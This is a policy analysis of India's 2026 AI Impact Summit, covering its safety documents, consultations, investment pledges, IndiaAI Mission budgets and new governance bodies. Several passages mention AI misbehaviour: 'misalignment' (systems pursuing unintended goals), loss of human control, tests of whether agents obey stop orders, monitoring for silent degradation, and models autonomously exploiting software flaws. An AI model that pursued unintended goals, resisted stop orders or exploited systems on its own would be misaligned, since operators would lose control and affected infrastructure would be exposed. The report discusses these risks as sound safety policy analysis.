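Many press reports said that India had dropped safety from the summit. Ravindran rejected this charge on the Singh and Ravindran podcast, as did its host. He estimated that more than 60 percent of the summit's events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters", and he pointed to his group's two documents and the promises that AI companies made at the summit. He also defended the change of emphasis, saying that it makes no sense to open the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk" in countries where AI could bring basic health care and schooling to people who lack them.

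The 60 percent figure gives his argument little support because it is a rough impression and includes access, the theme that critics said had displaced safety. The podcast's episode notes replace "access" with "trust", which makes the claim sound much stronger than what he said.

His point about the documents is better. The group did work on safety in the everyday sense of whether a system is reliable, fair and able to work in local languages. Singh and colleagues also take the Commons as evidence that India stayed in the safety discussion, even though it did not push for the word "safety" in the declaration. Ravindran's own idea of safety is wider still and includes job losses. But the company promises concern usage data and multilingual testing, so they do little to answer a complaint about severe risks.

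The argument about emphasis deserves to be taken seriously. A district with one doctor for tens of thousands of people is worse off for every year a useful tool is delayed, and a summit that opened with human extinction might well have lost the attention of people there. But this is a reason to put severe risks second, which is roughly what the critics accuse India of doing. The argument also depends heavily on how likely those risks are. If the chance were one in a million, he would be right to start elsewhere. But he gives no evidence for that figure, which he may not have meant literally, and the size of the risk is what people disagree about.

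The declaration gives him little support. Its section on "secure and trusted AI" favours "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions, and does not name any severe risks.

The two documents seem much the same. Neither Ravindran nor CPPR mentions weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control in describing them. The only hint of these risks is Civilsdaily's report that the benchmarks would cover "misalignment", meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The full texts could contain more. But Ravindran had a whole interview in which to defend his group's record on safety, and he did not mention a passage on biological weapons or loss of control, which would have been his best evidence. The documents probably have no substantial passage on either. If so, the subject dropped out between two texts with the same chair, since the Guidelines had named loss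 of control and attacks on critical infrastructure only a month before the Chennai meeting.

There are decent reasons to keep some tests out of a public repository. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain dangerous details, and developers can train their models to pass once the questions are public. These reasons are weaker for tests of loss of control. A test of whether an AI agent obeys its operator's order to stop contains no dangerous details, and it would be useful to a government putting agents into public services.

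By June, Ravindran was worried about one of the missing subjects. AI models had begun to find and exploit software flaws on their own, which he said people had not really expected. He was concerned that models anyone can download seemed to be catching up with the restricted ones, and that India had to rely on other countries' models to check its own software. He wanted India to work out safe procedures for using those models and to start patching quickly. In the long run, he expected developers to routinely test all code with AI models. His group had finished its work before any of this happened, and nothing in the public descriptions of its two documents would help an Indian agency respond.

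### Where the people and ideas went

Ravindran now sits on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which summarises research for governments on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. He is the only Indian among its forty members, according to SuperKalam's *Guardrails in AI growth to protect developing nations*. The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. South Centre dates the vote to 12 February 2026, four days before the summit opened, although the podcast's notes say he was appointed after the summit. His work for the summit may still have helped him get the seat.

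Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so the seat belongs to Ravindran and not to any Indian institution. It does put him in regular contact with people who take severe AI risks very seriously. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, is one of the panel's two co-chairs. Ravindran recommends the previous edition of that report and says he disagrees with "many things" in the current one. Asked for the most overused term in AI safety, he named two, "existential risk" and "explainability".

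At home, the safety group's chair also sits on TPEC, the expert committee that the government set up in April. This gives him ongoing access to Indian policymakers, which the group never had.

The research network also continued after the summit, at least formally. Ravindran calls it an unofficial outcome of the summit, with the IndiaAI Mission's approval but no government backing. Its members are research institutes and civil society groups, mostly in developing countries, including Digital Futures Lab in India and ITS Rio in Brazil. Unlike the Commons, it set out to produce new tests, so it could one day supply the Odia question set that the health department needs.

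## Consultations and events before the summit

Most people could not join a working group. They could still reach the organisers by answering a public consultation or holding an event under the summit's name. Hundreds of organisations held events, but the best-supported claim to have influenced a summit text comes from a project that also had access to the government's expert groups.

### How an event became official

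IndiaAI's *Call for Proposals* allowed government agencies, universities, companies, think tanks, charities, international bodies and industry associations to apply to hold events. Each event had to take place between 11 August 2025 and 31 January 2026 and relate to the summit's themes. Almost any format was acceptable, from a hackathon to a fireside chat, as long as people could attend in person. IndiaAI also considered the organisation's track record and whether the event would include under-represented groups.

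Approval mainly brought publicity and the right to use the summit's logo. Organisers paid for the venue, travel and interpreters themselves. In exceptional cases IndiaAI would reimburse up to 200,000 rupees for an event in India, or 500,000 for one abroad, against invoices after the event. A college in Jaipur that had approval for 200,000 rupees and spent 150,000, for example, would have to pay the 150,000 first and then claim it back. A company or a large think tank can do this far more easily than a group of village health workers.

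The organiser had to send IndiaAI a summary report in a set format, with photographs, within seven days. IndiaAI wanted the events to produce "concrete recommendations" for the summit, but it did not promise to answer the reports or pass them to a working group. It could publish the reports but did not have to. Affiliation did not mean the government endorsed anything said at an event.

### How many events and responses

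MeitY said in a statement of 2 February 2026 that it had received more than 1,300 proposals and that more than 500 events had taken place. The gap suggests that IndiaAI turned many proposals down, although some organisers may have withdrawn or still been waiting.

The best breakdown by location comes from MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, who shortly before the summit gave a slightly lower total of about 480 events, including 83 in 30 other countries. An earlier count, in AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on democratizing AI*, was about 300, including 57 abroad. In both counts, a little under a fifth of the events took place outside India.

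The Observer Research Foundation's *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* collects recommendations from 22 events that the New Delhi think tank hosted around the world. The foundation expected the recommendations to contribute to the leaders' declaration, but the declaration is so general that it is hard to tell whether they did.

IndiaAI announced a series of public video consultations for the week of 2 June 2025. That month MyGov, the government's website for public participation, also invited written comments on the summit's themes and intended results. AI Spectrum India reports that more than 600 citizens responded. The draft AI Governance Guidelines had drawn about four times as many responses, perhaps because people had a text to criticise.

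AI Spectrum India credits these consultations with shaping the themes of the working groups. This may be right, since the summit's website still listed the themes as "TBA" in early June. The comments on MyGov's *Public Consultation* page varied in usefulness. One person repeated the wording of the invitation, and another mostly praised the prime minister. A third, who managed IT for a smart-city company, had missed a video session on 14 June and wrote instead.

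### Open source and copyright in Hyderabad

On 31 January 2026, the last day of the official period, the digital rights group SFLC.in held a consultation at IIIT Hyderabad, a technology institute. SFLC.in's partners for the event were the Linux Foundation, the Indian open-source group FOSS United, and VISWAM.ai, which builds Telugu speech datasets from public contributions. SFLC.in's *Understanding Trust and Safety in AI* summarises the consultation's two closed roundtables.

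The first was about open-source AI. Participants asked whether developers who take public money should have to publish their methods and their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They also discussed public audits to check whether AI systems serve poor and remote communities.

The second dealt with a working paper on AI and copyright from the department for industry and internal trade. Speakers objected that the department's proposed licensing model would give authors and artists no way to keep their work out of AI training. They doubted that the payments would reach most creators and worried about corruption in the societies that would collect the money. The speakers included the president of the Editors Guild of India and the founder of a gig workers' union.

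SFLC.in's report was due by 7 February, and EU governments had a nearly final declaration by 10 February, so these views had little time to influence the summit. SFLC.in says policymakers took part, but none of the speakers it lists worked for a ministry. The copyright paper belonged to another department, so a report to IndiaAI was not an obvious way to change it. SFLC.in does not claim in its summary that the discussion altered any official text.

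One text came out of the day, a draft licence for datasets published by SFLC.in and VISWAM.ai, who must have written it beforehand. It is modelled on the "copyleft" licences of open-source software. A company that corrected a set of Telugu recordings and trained a model on them, for example, would have to credit the original provider and share the corrected set under the same licence. It could not claim to own the data. The two organisations asked for public comments and planned more consultations. The licence may be the event's most promising result, because they can finish and use it without any ministry's approval.

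### The law university's participation project

In March 2025, the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, an international forum on technology and human rights, began urging officials to include civil society and academics in the summit. Their project, Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI), held seven events between June and December, in Oslo, Buenos Aires, Cape Town, New Delhi, Geneva and twice in Barcelona. The government accredited four of them, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*.

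In *Insights Document*, Mago and Tewari report that participants asked for investment in neglected languages, protection for the gig workers who label training data, and databases of AI incidents. On safety, participants warned against a narrow focus on existential risks and wanted more attention to harms already happening. The project therefore put little pressure on the organisers to take up frontier safety.

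The request on languages has the clearest link to a summit outcome. MAP-AI contributed to two Expert Engagement Groups in the summit process. The Global Network Initiative says this helped shape the multilingual part of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, the voluntary promises by AI companies that the government announced at the summit. In that part, the companies promised to test their models in more languages.

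The claim is plausible, because the project had put its request in writing before the summit and had access to people working on the outcomes. But it is the organisers' own account, and the request only loosely matches the promise, since the document asked for investment and representative data, while the companies promised tests. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, credit years of work by language-technology experts, civil society and academics. Jhalak Kakkar, who runs the law university's centre, is a co-author. The Indian government also had its own reasons to want models that work in Indian languages, so the companies might well have made the promise without MAP-AI.

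The project's effect on who was in New Delhi is more certain. It helped 52 civil society leaders, mostly from developing countries, attend. Its public meeting on 17 February, an official satellite event, drew more than 400 people, including 46 from governments.

### A regional meeting in Lucknow

Seven states held official regional conferences before the summit: Meghalaya, Gujarat, Odisha, Madhya Pradesh, Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan and Kerala. MeitY presented them as a way to ground national priorities in regional needs. Only Odisha and Uttar Pradesh also hosted a hybrid meeting of a working group, so people in the other five states had no drafters nearby to talk to.

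The group on economic growth and social good met in Lucknow, the capital of Uttar Pradesh, in January and went on to deliver the Global AI Impact Commons. That makes Lucknow a good place to look for regional influence. But IndiaAI's page on the group doesn't record what anyone in Lucknow proposed or what the group accepted, so any influence from Uttar Pradesh on the Commons can't be traced further.

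### What organisers kept going

The official programme had a closing date, and IndiaAI had ruled out any continuing financial obligation to organisers, so anything that lasted beyond it had to rely on an organiser's own money and staff.

MAP-AI has the best record of activity after February. On 18 March, it advised the United Nations on the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in its *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* (2026), and it later announced plans for the UN's technology meetings in Geneva in July. On 24 March, *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* (Sarkar, 2026) launched a series of articles on the Delhi discussions. The Global Network Initiative lists an open letter on human rights in AI governance from more than 80 organisations and experts.

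Most of this work is directed at the United Nations and the next summit in Geneva, and little of it at Indian ministries. The Indian institution behind it, the law university's centre, was more than ten years old when the summit opened. The summit gave the centre a project with a foreign partner and many new contacts abroad.

Some side events may also become regular. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, observe that meetings outside the main programme have become more formal as the official summits have narrowed their focus. Their examples include MAP-AI's February meeting, a research colloquium for developing countries and AI Safety Connect, which concerns frontier safety. But side events that travel with the summits will probably move to Geneva and leave little behind in India.

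### Whether civil society had influence

In January, before the summit opened, the AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group, called the summits' channels for participation "often box-checking". After the summit, Erika Guevara Rosas said in Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) that strong engagement with civil society and affected communities on rights was "woefully absent from the start". JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* reports a similar complaint from a coalition of digital rights groups that the summit had made little real use of grassroots organisations' recommendations, such as transparency duties and independent oversight.

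The MAP-AI events alone show that civil society was not missing altogether, if that is what Amnesty meant. Its complaint is stronger as one about rights. The government gave civil society groups rooms, logos and places on panels, but Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the declaration does little about human rights.

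Their article deserves particular weight because its four authors lead the two organisations behind MAP-AI and so had good reason to present their access as a success. They credit India with opening the summit to more people, but found that this did little to connect civil society's discussions to decisions. The organisers did not let civil society attend on the day Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives.

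In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, Gupta (2026) analysed the 793 public events in the summit's programme. Government bodies were involved in organising about 40 percent of them, and multinational companies and industry associations ran another 35 percent, which left a quarter for everyone else. Company executives had their own roundtable, but there was no comparable session for civil society. Gupta founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, which often criticises the government, but anyone with the programme could check these counts.

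The government's case rests on how widely it consulted. It can point to more than 500 organisations, 600 written responses and 500 events, and to a summit open to the public. In December 2025 Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, told parliament that India's AI strategy followed "extensive consultation with stakeholders", according to the Press Information Bureau. The Global Network Initiative partly agrees, saying that its talks with officials made the government more open to outside participation. This is good evidence that many people had a chance to speak, but it doesn't address the critics' complaint, which is about who made the decisions.

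On 20 January Krishnan spoke at a pre-summit event on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Nasscom, India's software industry association, and the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, hosted the event. The forum's *Taking stock* reports that he favoured regulation "only when necessary". He had told another industry meeting much the same in December, so he already held this view before the event.

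The schedule made it even harder for events to influence the working groups. The last working group met on 20 January, but IndiaAI accepted events until the 31st. Even an earlier event could come too late for the most relevant group. *From Principles to Practice* (Rao, Sharma and Soni, 2026) records a discussion in Washington on 14 January about how to keep control of AI agents. Participants wanted AI systems to propose plans, humans to approve them, and predictable software to carry them out. They also wanted constant monitoring to catch systems that get worse without setting off an alarm. These proposals were closer to frontier safety than anything in the public descriptions of the safety group's documents, but that group had already met in Chennai five weeks earlier.

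MeitY could settle much of the dispute by publishing what it received. If organisers followed the rules, IndiaAI has about 500 event reports and the right to release them. In Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*, written just after the summit, the MAP-AI organisers asked future hosts to publish written submissions and explain how they affected the final decisions. This request suggests that India had not done so.

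## Research partnerships and funding announcements

The largest sums announced at the summit were for data centres. Research got far less, and very little of that went to safety research. The totals also include plans that companies still have to finance, public budgets that the government has barely spent, and projects announced months earlier.

### How announcements become money

India's cabinet first sets a programme's total public funding for several years. Parliament then approves a budget each year, the finance ministry revises it partway through, and the ministry in charge spends what it can. That ministry may therefore spend almost nothing on a programme with a large total.

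Companies often announce data centres before they have raised the money. AM Intelligence, set up by the founders of the Indian renewable energy producer Greenko, plans to spend $8 billion on one gigawatt of computing capacity. In August 2026 it placed a binding order for 9,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to Business Standard's *Data centre firm AM Intelligence orders 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin systems* (2026). Two months later it was still seeking $3 billion in bonds and bank loans to pay for Nvidia chips, according to Business Standard's *AI firm AM Intelligence seeks $3 billion financing for Nvidia chips order* (2026). The plan may be unrelated to the summit, but companies that pledged data centres there have to order equipment and raise money in much the same way.

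Grants to researchers are smaller and slower. Suppose a company announces a $10 million fund for AI in farming, and a professor in Ludhiana wants to test a model that spots crop disease. The company has to publish a call for proposals, choose hers and sign an agreement with her university. She can't hire anyone until the first instalment arrives, perhaps a year after the announcement.

Her university might instead sign a memorandum of understanding with a university abroad. She could get visiting students and a co-author from that, but probably no money, because these agreements usually leave each side to find its own funding.

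### Who counted the $250 billion

At his closing briefing on 20 February, Ashwini Vaishnaw put the pledges at more than $250 billion for infrastructure and about $20 billion of venture capital for deep tech (startups built on new science or engineering). According to Digital Watch's transcript, *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said he had just asked "Abhishekji and Krishnanji" and that the number was growing each day. He almost certainly meant Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission and S. Krishnan of MeitY, which would mean the figures came from the summit's organisers.

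Three days later, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Vaishnaw expected over $200 billion in AI and deep tech within two years. Jitin Prasada later told the Lok Sabha that commitments exceeded $250 billion "across the AI value chain", including models, hardware and applications, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*. Another statement had applied the same $250 billion figure to infrastructure alone. Officials have not published a list of pledges that would show what the figure covers.

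The two-year period is hard to believe. Two Indian conglomerates announced most of the money, with Reliance planning to spend $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. At an even pace, they would together spend about $50 billion in the first two years. Prasada also told parliament that large Indian companies had announced "over $100 billion", though Reliance and Adani alone had announced more than twice that. Officials may have counted only part of the long-term plans, but then it is unclear what made up the rest of the $250 billion.

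| Investor | Pledge | Period | First announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and its telecom arm Jio | $110 billion for data centres and computing | Seven years | At the summit |
| Adani | $100 billion for data centres on renewable power | By 2035 | At the summit |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion in India | Not stated | 2025 |
| Google | $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam | Not stated | October 2025 |
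| Lightspeed | $10 billion of venture capital | Not stated | At the summit |
| General Catalyst | $5 billion of venture capital | Not stated | At the summit |
| Blackstone and others | $600 million of equity in Neysa, an Indian AI cloud startup | Not stated | At the summit |

The amounts come from Nolan and Kulkarni. Microsoft said at the summit that it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030, which could easily be mistaken for new money for India. Kulkarni lists Google's hub among the summit's announcements, although Google had announced it four months earlier. If officials counted older pledges from both Microsoft and Google, four companies would account for $242.5 billion, nearly the whole infrastructure total.

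For some deals, companies announced the capacity but not the price. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) will build a 100-megawatt data centre, expandable to one gigawatt, with OpenAI as its first customer. These figures come from *India AI Impact Summit 2026: A Technological Turning Point* (2026), a paper by Vinod Rai, India's former auditor general. The chipmaker AMD also agreed with TCS to deploy up to 200 megawatts.

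Vaishnaw argued that the exact numbers mattered less than the confidence in India that they showed. His argument has some merit, because companies do not usually announce such sums for a country where they don't expect to invest. But in the budget of 1 February, the government had already promised foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. That gave companies a strong reason to build in India regardless of the summit.

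Mishra, in *The India AI Impact Summit Aftermath*, describes gigawatt-scale sites being built in Gujarat, with about 120 megawatts due by the end of the year. The article is undated and cites no sources, so this is weak evidence. The planned chip orders are better documented. Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) reports that in August Yotta, which also supplies the IndiaAI Mission, was planning to order 50,000 Vera Rubin chips and 45,000 of an earlier type. Neither report connects the investment to a particular promise made in New Delhi.

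### One pledge from the stage to an order

The best-documented summit pledge is from Larsen & Toubro (L&T), the Indian engineering group. In February L&T announced a proposed venture with Nvidia to build India's largest "AI factory", a data centre for training and running AI models. Kulkarni describes it as gigawatt-scale and says it would come under the IndiaAI Mission.

On 23 November L&T announced that its group company Vyoma.AI had won a multi-year order to install additional Nvidia B300 chips at its Chennai data centre. Business Standard's *L&T bags large order worth ₹5,000 crore to deploy AI cluster* (2026) values the order at 5,000 crore rupees, about $550 million at 90 rupees to the dollar. The word "additional" suggests the site already had some.

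The order is better evidence than the February announcement, because it means a customer has agreed to pay. But it is not publicly known who the customer is, whether the order belongs to the venture with Nvidia, or whether L&T has received any money. L&T could also have built and sold the Chennai capacity without the summit. Nine months after the announcement, the public record shows an order but no payment. A named customer and revenue in L&T's accounts would complete that record.

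A public subsidy to Sarvam, an Indian AI startup, can be traced in more detail, though it began before the summit. The government chose Sarvam in April 2025 to build a large Indian language model. According to the blog veda.ng, which relies on press reports for the terms, Sarvam needed 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six months at a cost of 246.71 crore rupees. The government agreed to cover 98.68 crore in return for debentures, a form of debt, convertible into a stake of 1–2%. The reported figures are at least consistent, since that many chips supply about 18 million hours over six months, at roughly 138 rupees an hour, close to the mission's usual price for an H100.

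At the summit, Sarvam launched a model with 105 billion parameters, which the subsidy seems to have helped produce. No official record of the actual payment is public.

### The IndiaAI Mission's budget and spending

The cabinet approved 10,371.92 crore rupees for the mission in March 2024, as PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* records. Spread over five years, that is about $1.15 billion, less than half a percent of the pledges Vaishnaw announced. Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published the yearly figures in March 2026, in crores of rupees:

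| Financial year (April–March) | MeitY's request | Original budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 by 31 December |
| 2026–27 | 2,000 | 1,000 | – | – |

By the end of 2025, nearly two years after its approval, the mission had spent about 276 crore rupees, or 2.7% of its total budget. IndiaAI had received 401 crore rupees by 9 February 2026, according to veda.ng. Even if the mission spent its whole revised budget for 2025–26 and spends all of this year's, it will have used less than 18% of its total budget after three of its five years.

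Business Standard (2026) reports that the finance ministry set the 2026–27 budget at ₹1,000 crore, half the previous year's original budget, because of this low spending. That is still 25% more than the previous year's revised budget, according to PRS, an Indian research institute that follows parliament. The government presented the budget two weeks before the summit, so the summit did not cause the cut.

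*India AI Mission* (2026), from the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, says the government had "disbursed" more than 1,100 crore in computing subsidies, over 85% of it to companies and groups building Indian models. The whole mission had received only about 400 crore, so the larger figure cannot be cash paid out and is probably the value of the subsidies the government had approved. The proportion still shows that model builders were to get most of the computing support.

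On 24 February, three days after the extended summit closed, the parliamentary committee questioned MeitY officials. Members asked why the ministry was late in procuring the 10,000 GPUs it had promised, even though it was publicly saying it had 38,000. The confusion is understandable because private cloud companies, not the mission, buy and own those chips. The companies offer them at agreed prices, and the government pays part of the bill when an approved user rents one.

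A MeitY official, asked about the summit, promised the committee an archive of session videos and a directory of exhibitors, and said follow-up would be the ministry's "highest priority". A register of the investment pledges, showing how much has been paid so far, would have been more useful.

The mission grew after February, but this looks like an existing plan catching up with its schedule, since the mission already had a target of 15 to 20 models. According to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), by March MeitY had chosen twelve teams to build Indian models. By August it had chosen twenty, and 237 other projects had approval for cheap computing.

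At his closing briefing Vaishnaw also announced a second phase, AI Mission 2.0, which he said would be "definitely bigger" and bring a "new level of safety". By early December there was no public sign that the cabinet had approved it or given it a budget, and until both happen it adds no public funding.

### The computing tender of October 2026

On 8 October Vaishnaw said the government had invited bids to supply computing power for five years. The government estimated demand at 10,000 GPUs, and the first tender was for 5,000, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Four days later, an unnamed official put the latest round at 10,000 in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The official may have been quoting the demand estimate.

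Both numbers are well below the 20,000 extra GPUs announced at the summit, which Kulkarni said India was adding "in the immediate term". The rest could still come in later rounds.

Under the existing scheme, cloud companies bear the cost of chips that nobody rents. Veda.ng, citing an Economic Times report, says that companies had committed 33,099 GPUs to the mission but that users were running only 7,418 of them, or 22%. This probably explains much of the underspending, since the government owes no subsidy on idle chips. Under the tender, the government would instead buy five years of computing time in advance and allocate it to startups and researchers as they apply. This would guarantee suppliers an income and shift the risk of unused chips to the government.

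Another government official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" of GPUs in India. The government therefore also planned to let suppliers sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. Yet on 25 October Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI developers were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both could be true if the idle chips are the wrong type or if startups find it too hard to qualify for the subsidised ones, and in either case buying more chips would not be enough.

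The government had not published a cost for the tender, but past bids allow a rough estimate. Running 5,000 GPUs around the clock for five years comes to 219 million GPU-hours. At nearly 115 rupees an hour, the average lowest bid after the first three rounds, that would cost about 2,500 crore rupees. This is 500 crore a year, half the mission's current budget. Ten thousand GPUs would cost about 5,000 crore, more than the 4,563 crore set aside for computing over the mission's life.

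Newer chips could raise the cost further. In May 2025 the lowest bid for Nvidia's B200 was 323 rupees an hour, though a five-year contract should be cheaper. Users may pay part of the bill, which would reduce the government's share. If the tender goes ahead in full, it could end the mission's underspending within a year even if most of the chips go unused, so higher spending would be poor evidence that researchers were getting more computing.

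### Grants and university partnerships

Research grants were a small part of what companies announced. Google announced a $30 million AI for Science fund, a separate $30 million challenge for AI in government, and a climate technology centre with the Indian government. Nolan does not say how much of either $30 million is for India. The Aditya Birla Group said it would set up Birla AI Labs to combine applied work with basic research, but this is a company laboratory, not a grant to a university.

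Indian universities were central to two partnerships tied to the summit. IIT Madras helped launch the research network on AI testing, and National Law University Delhi ran the MAP-AI project on civil society participation. The table lists both with the other research announcements.

| Announcement | Indian side | Partner | Sum and term | Purpose | Evidence since February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
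| Research network on AI testing | CeRAI at IIT Madras | Four organisations | Not known | Five first projects, including health information systems and multilingual benchmarks | Ravindran discussed it in June; no results known |
| MAP-AI | National Law University Delhi | Global Network Initiative | Sum not known; began March 2025 | Civil society's role in AI governance | Advice to the UN and articles in March |
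| AI for Science fund | Not specified | Google | $30 million; term not known | Research that uses AI | No Indian grant known |
| Climate technology centre | Indian government | Google | Not known | Climate technology | Not known |
| Safety and cybersecurity research | Not named | Not named | Not known | AI safety and defence against cyberattacks | Cannot be traced without names |

Universities often announce agreements only on their own websites, so Indian institutions probably signed others around the summit. None of the five is known to have a published contract with a sum, a term and a list of staff. MAP-AI is mainly about participation and only loosely a research project. The IIT Madras network is closer to safety research, though its known projects test whether AI is reliable in ordinary use. The science group's network has no known funding of its own.

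The safety and cybersecurity research would matter most for frontier safety. Rai calls it a "significant announcement" and describes partnerships between telecom firms, cybersecurity companies and research institutions to protect critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks. No partner or laboratory is named, so it counts only as an intention.

Public money reaches more Indian researchers than these partnerships do, but official figures exaggerate how many. In March MeitY told parliament that the mission supported more than 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students. The committee's report makes clear that these are the mission's targets. *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*, on the government portal Vikaspedia, reports that 686 fellowships were awarded across 178 institutions, including those for undergraduates.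 The 500 doctoral fellows in the AI Governance Guidelines were therefore probably also a target.

Two larger public funds support research outside the mission. Takshashila describes a research and innovation fund of one lakh crore rupees (one trillion) over six years, which makes cheap long-term loans to companies and can invest in startups. A national research foundation gives grants and is meant to raise 50,000 crore rupees over five years, including 14,000 crore from the central government. Both funds cover AI among many other subjects, and neither has a published amount for AI or for safety. Both predate the summit, so they are not among its results.

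### How much of the research money is for safety

The best figures come from MeitY's *इंडिया एआई मिशन का कार्यान्वयन* (2026) ("Implementation of the IndiaAI Mission"), a written answer to the Lok Sabha on 11 March 2026 that divides the mission's total by component. "Safe and Trusted AI" gets 20.46 crore rupees (about $2.3 million) over five years, which has to cover the mission's 13 safety research projects, among other things.

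The share depends on what counts as research. Most of the mission's money is for computing power and startup finance, and much of that is not for research in the usual sense. A narrower comparison counts only the money for building Indian models (1,971.37 crore), developing applications (689.05 crore) and safety.

| Compared with | Total, crore rupees | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole mission | 10,371.92 | 0.20% |
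| Models, applications and safety | 2,680.88 | 0.76% |
| Models and safety only | 1,991.83 | 1.03% |

Safety of any kind gets between 0.2% and 1% of the planned money. Including Google's $30 million science fund would lower the upper figure only to about 0.9%, even if all of the fund went to India and none of it to safety.

These are plans, and actual spending could differ. MeitY has not published spending by component, so safety's share of the 276 crore spent by the end of 2025 could be anywhere from zero to 7.4%, which is what it would be if the mission had already used its whole safety allocation.

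The mission has no budget line for frontier safety. Its 2025–26 targets for the safety component were a framework and eight tools for "ethical AI", and the known research projects deal with subjects such as bias and transparency. No known project is about frontier risks, so the best estimate of the money set aside specifically for frontier safety is zero. Even if one of the 13 projects were about frontier risks and the projects split the whole allocation equally, frontier safety would get about 1.6 crore rupees, or 0.015% of the mission's budget and 0.08% of its money for models and safety.

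This count may miss some spending. A safety researcher might use subsidised chips or win a grant from the national research foundation, and foreign foundations may fund work at Indian universities without the government announcing it. The unnamed cybersecurity partnerships could also have real budgets. Even if this spending raised the safety share several times over, that share could still be small next to the money for building models.

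India could still do good safety research with a low share of the funding, because people cost far less than chips. If a doctoral student costs five lakh rupees (500,000) a year, 20.46 crore would support about 80 students for five years, which would be a serious research programme. But those students could not test the most capable models without computing power, access to the models and experienced supervisors, and the 20.46 crore also has to pay for the mission's other safety work.

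The summit did not change the five-year allocation for safety. The Rajya Sabha (2024) published the figure of 20.46 crore in December 2024, fourteen months before the summit, and MeitY repeated it less than three weeks after the summit. By 9 March the government had spent 65 crore on the summit, more than three times the safety allocation.

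## The permanent governance bodies created in April 2026

On 13 April 2026, less than eight weeks after the summit closed, MeitY issued two short orders. One created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), a committee of ministers and senior officials that coordinates AI policy. The other created the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to advise it. Unlike the working groups, both have public founding orders and no end date, which makes them the strongest candidates for a lasting institution from the months around the summit. Neither is known to have published anything by early December.

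### The AIGEG's members and powers

The founding order, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), lists ten members:

- the minister for electronics and IT, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as chair, and the junior minister, Jitin Prasada, as vice-chair;
- the Principal Scientific Adviser and the Chief Economic Adviser;
- the chief executive of NITI Aayog;
- the top civil servants for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology;
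- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat;
- MeitY's own secretary, as the convener who calls the meetings.

Ravindran's committee wanted the Principal Scientific Adviser to chair the group, but MeitY gave the job to its own minister, Vaishnaw. A minister can get other departments to act more easily than a scientist can. But MeitY also runs the IndiaAI Mission, which exists to spread AI, and it now supplies the chair, vice-chair and convener of the group that decides which uses of AI to delay. Vaishnaw is also the minister for railways and for information and broadcasting, so he has little time to spare.

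The group has nine duties. Several involve coordination: it aligns ministries and regulators, oversees national AI governance initiatives and develops India's position on the subject. It also studies emerging risks, regulatory gaps and the need to amend laws. The rest of its duties are mostly economic. It must draw up a ten-year AI deployment roadmap with industry, assess the effects on jobs in advance and plan for workers who lose out, although the labour ministry has no seat on the group.

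The group's only explicit tool for dealing with companies is to "issue guidelines" to hold them accountable for breaking local laws. MeitY created the group by administrative order, with Vaishnaw's approval but no new statute, so the group itself cannot fine a company, demand its test results or block the release of a model. Its members would have to use their own departments' existing powers. The order also includes no budget, staff, meeting schedule or duty to publish.

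### Sorting AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer"

The AIGEG's most unusual task is to sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". MeitY lists four things to consider: whether the data exist, whether people have the skills, whether the law is ready, and whether workers could adjust. The ministry does not define the categories, but their ordinary meanings are clear enough.

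Suppose a state government wants to use AI for three tasks. The first is translating land records. The state has the records and trained clerks, and nobody would lose work, so the group says "deploy". The second is reading chest X-rays in village clinics. Most of the available images come from city hospitals, and the law is unclear on who is liable for a missed case of tuberculosis, so the group says "pilot". The third is answering calls to a helpline. The software works well, but the helpline employs 3,000 people in a town with few other jobs, so the group says "defer".

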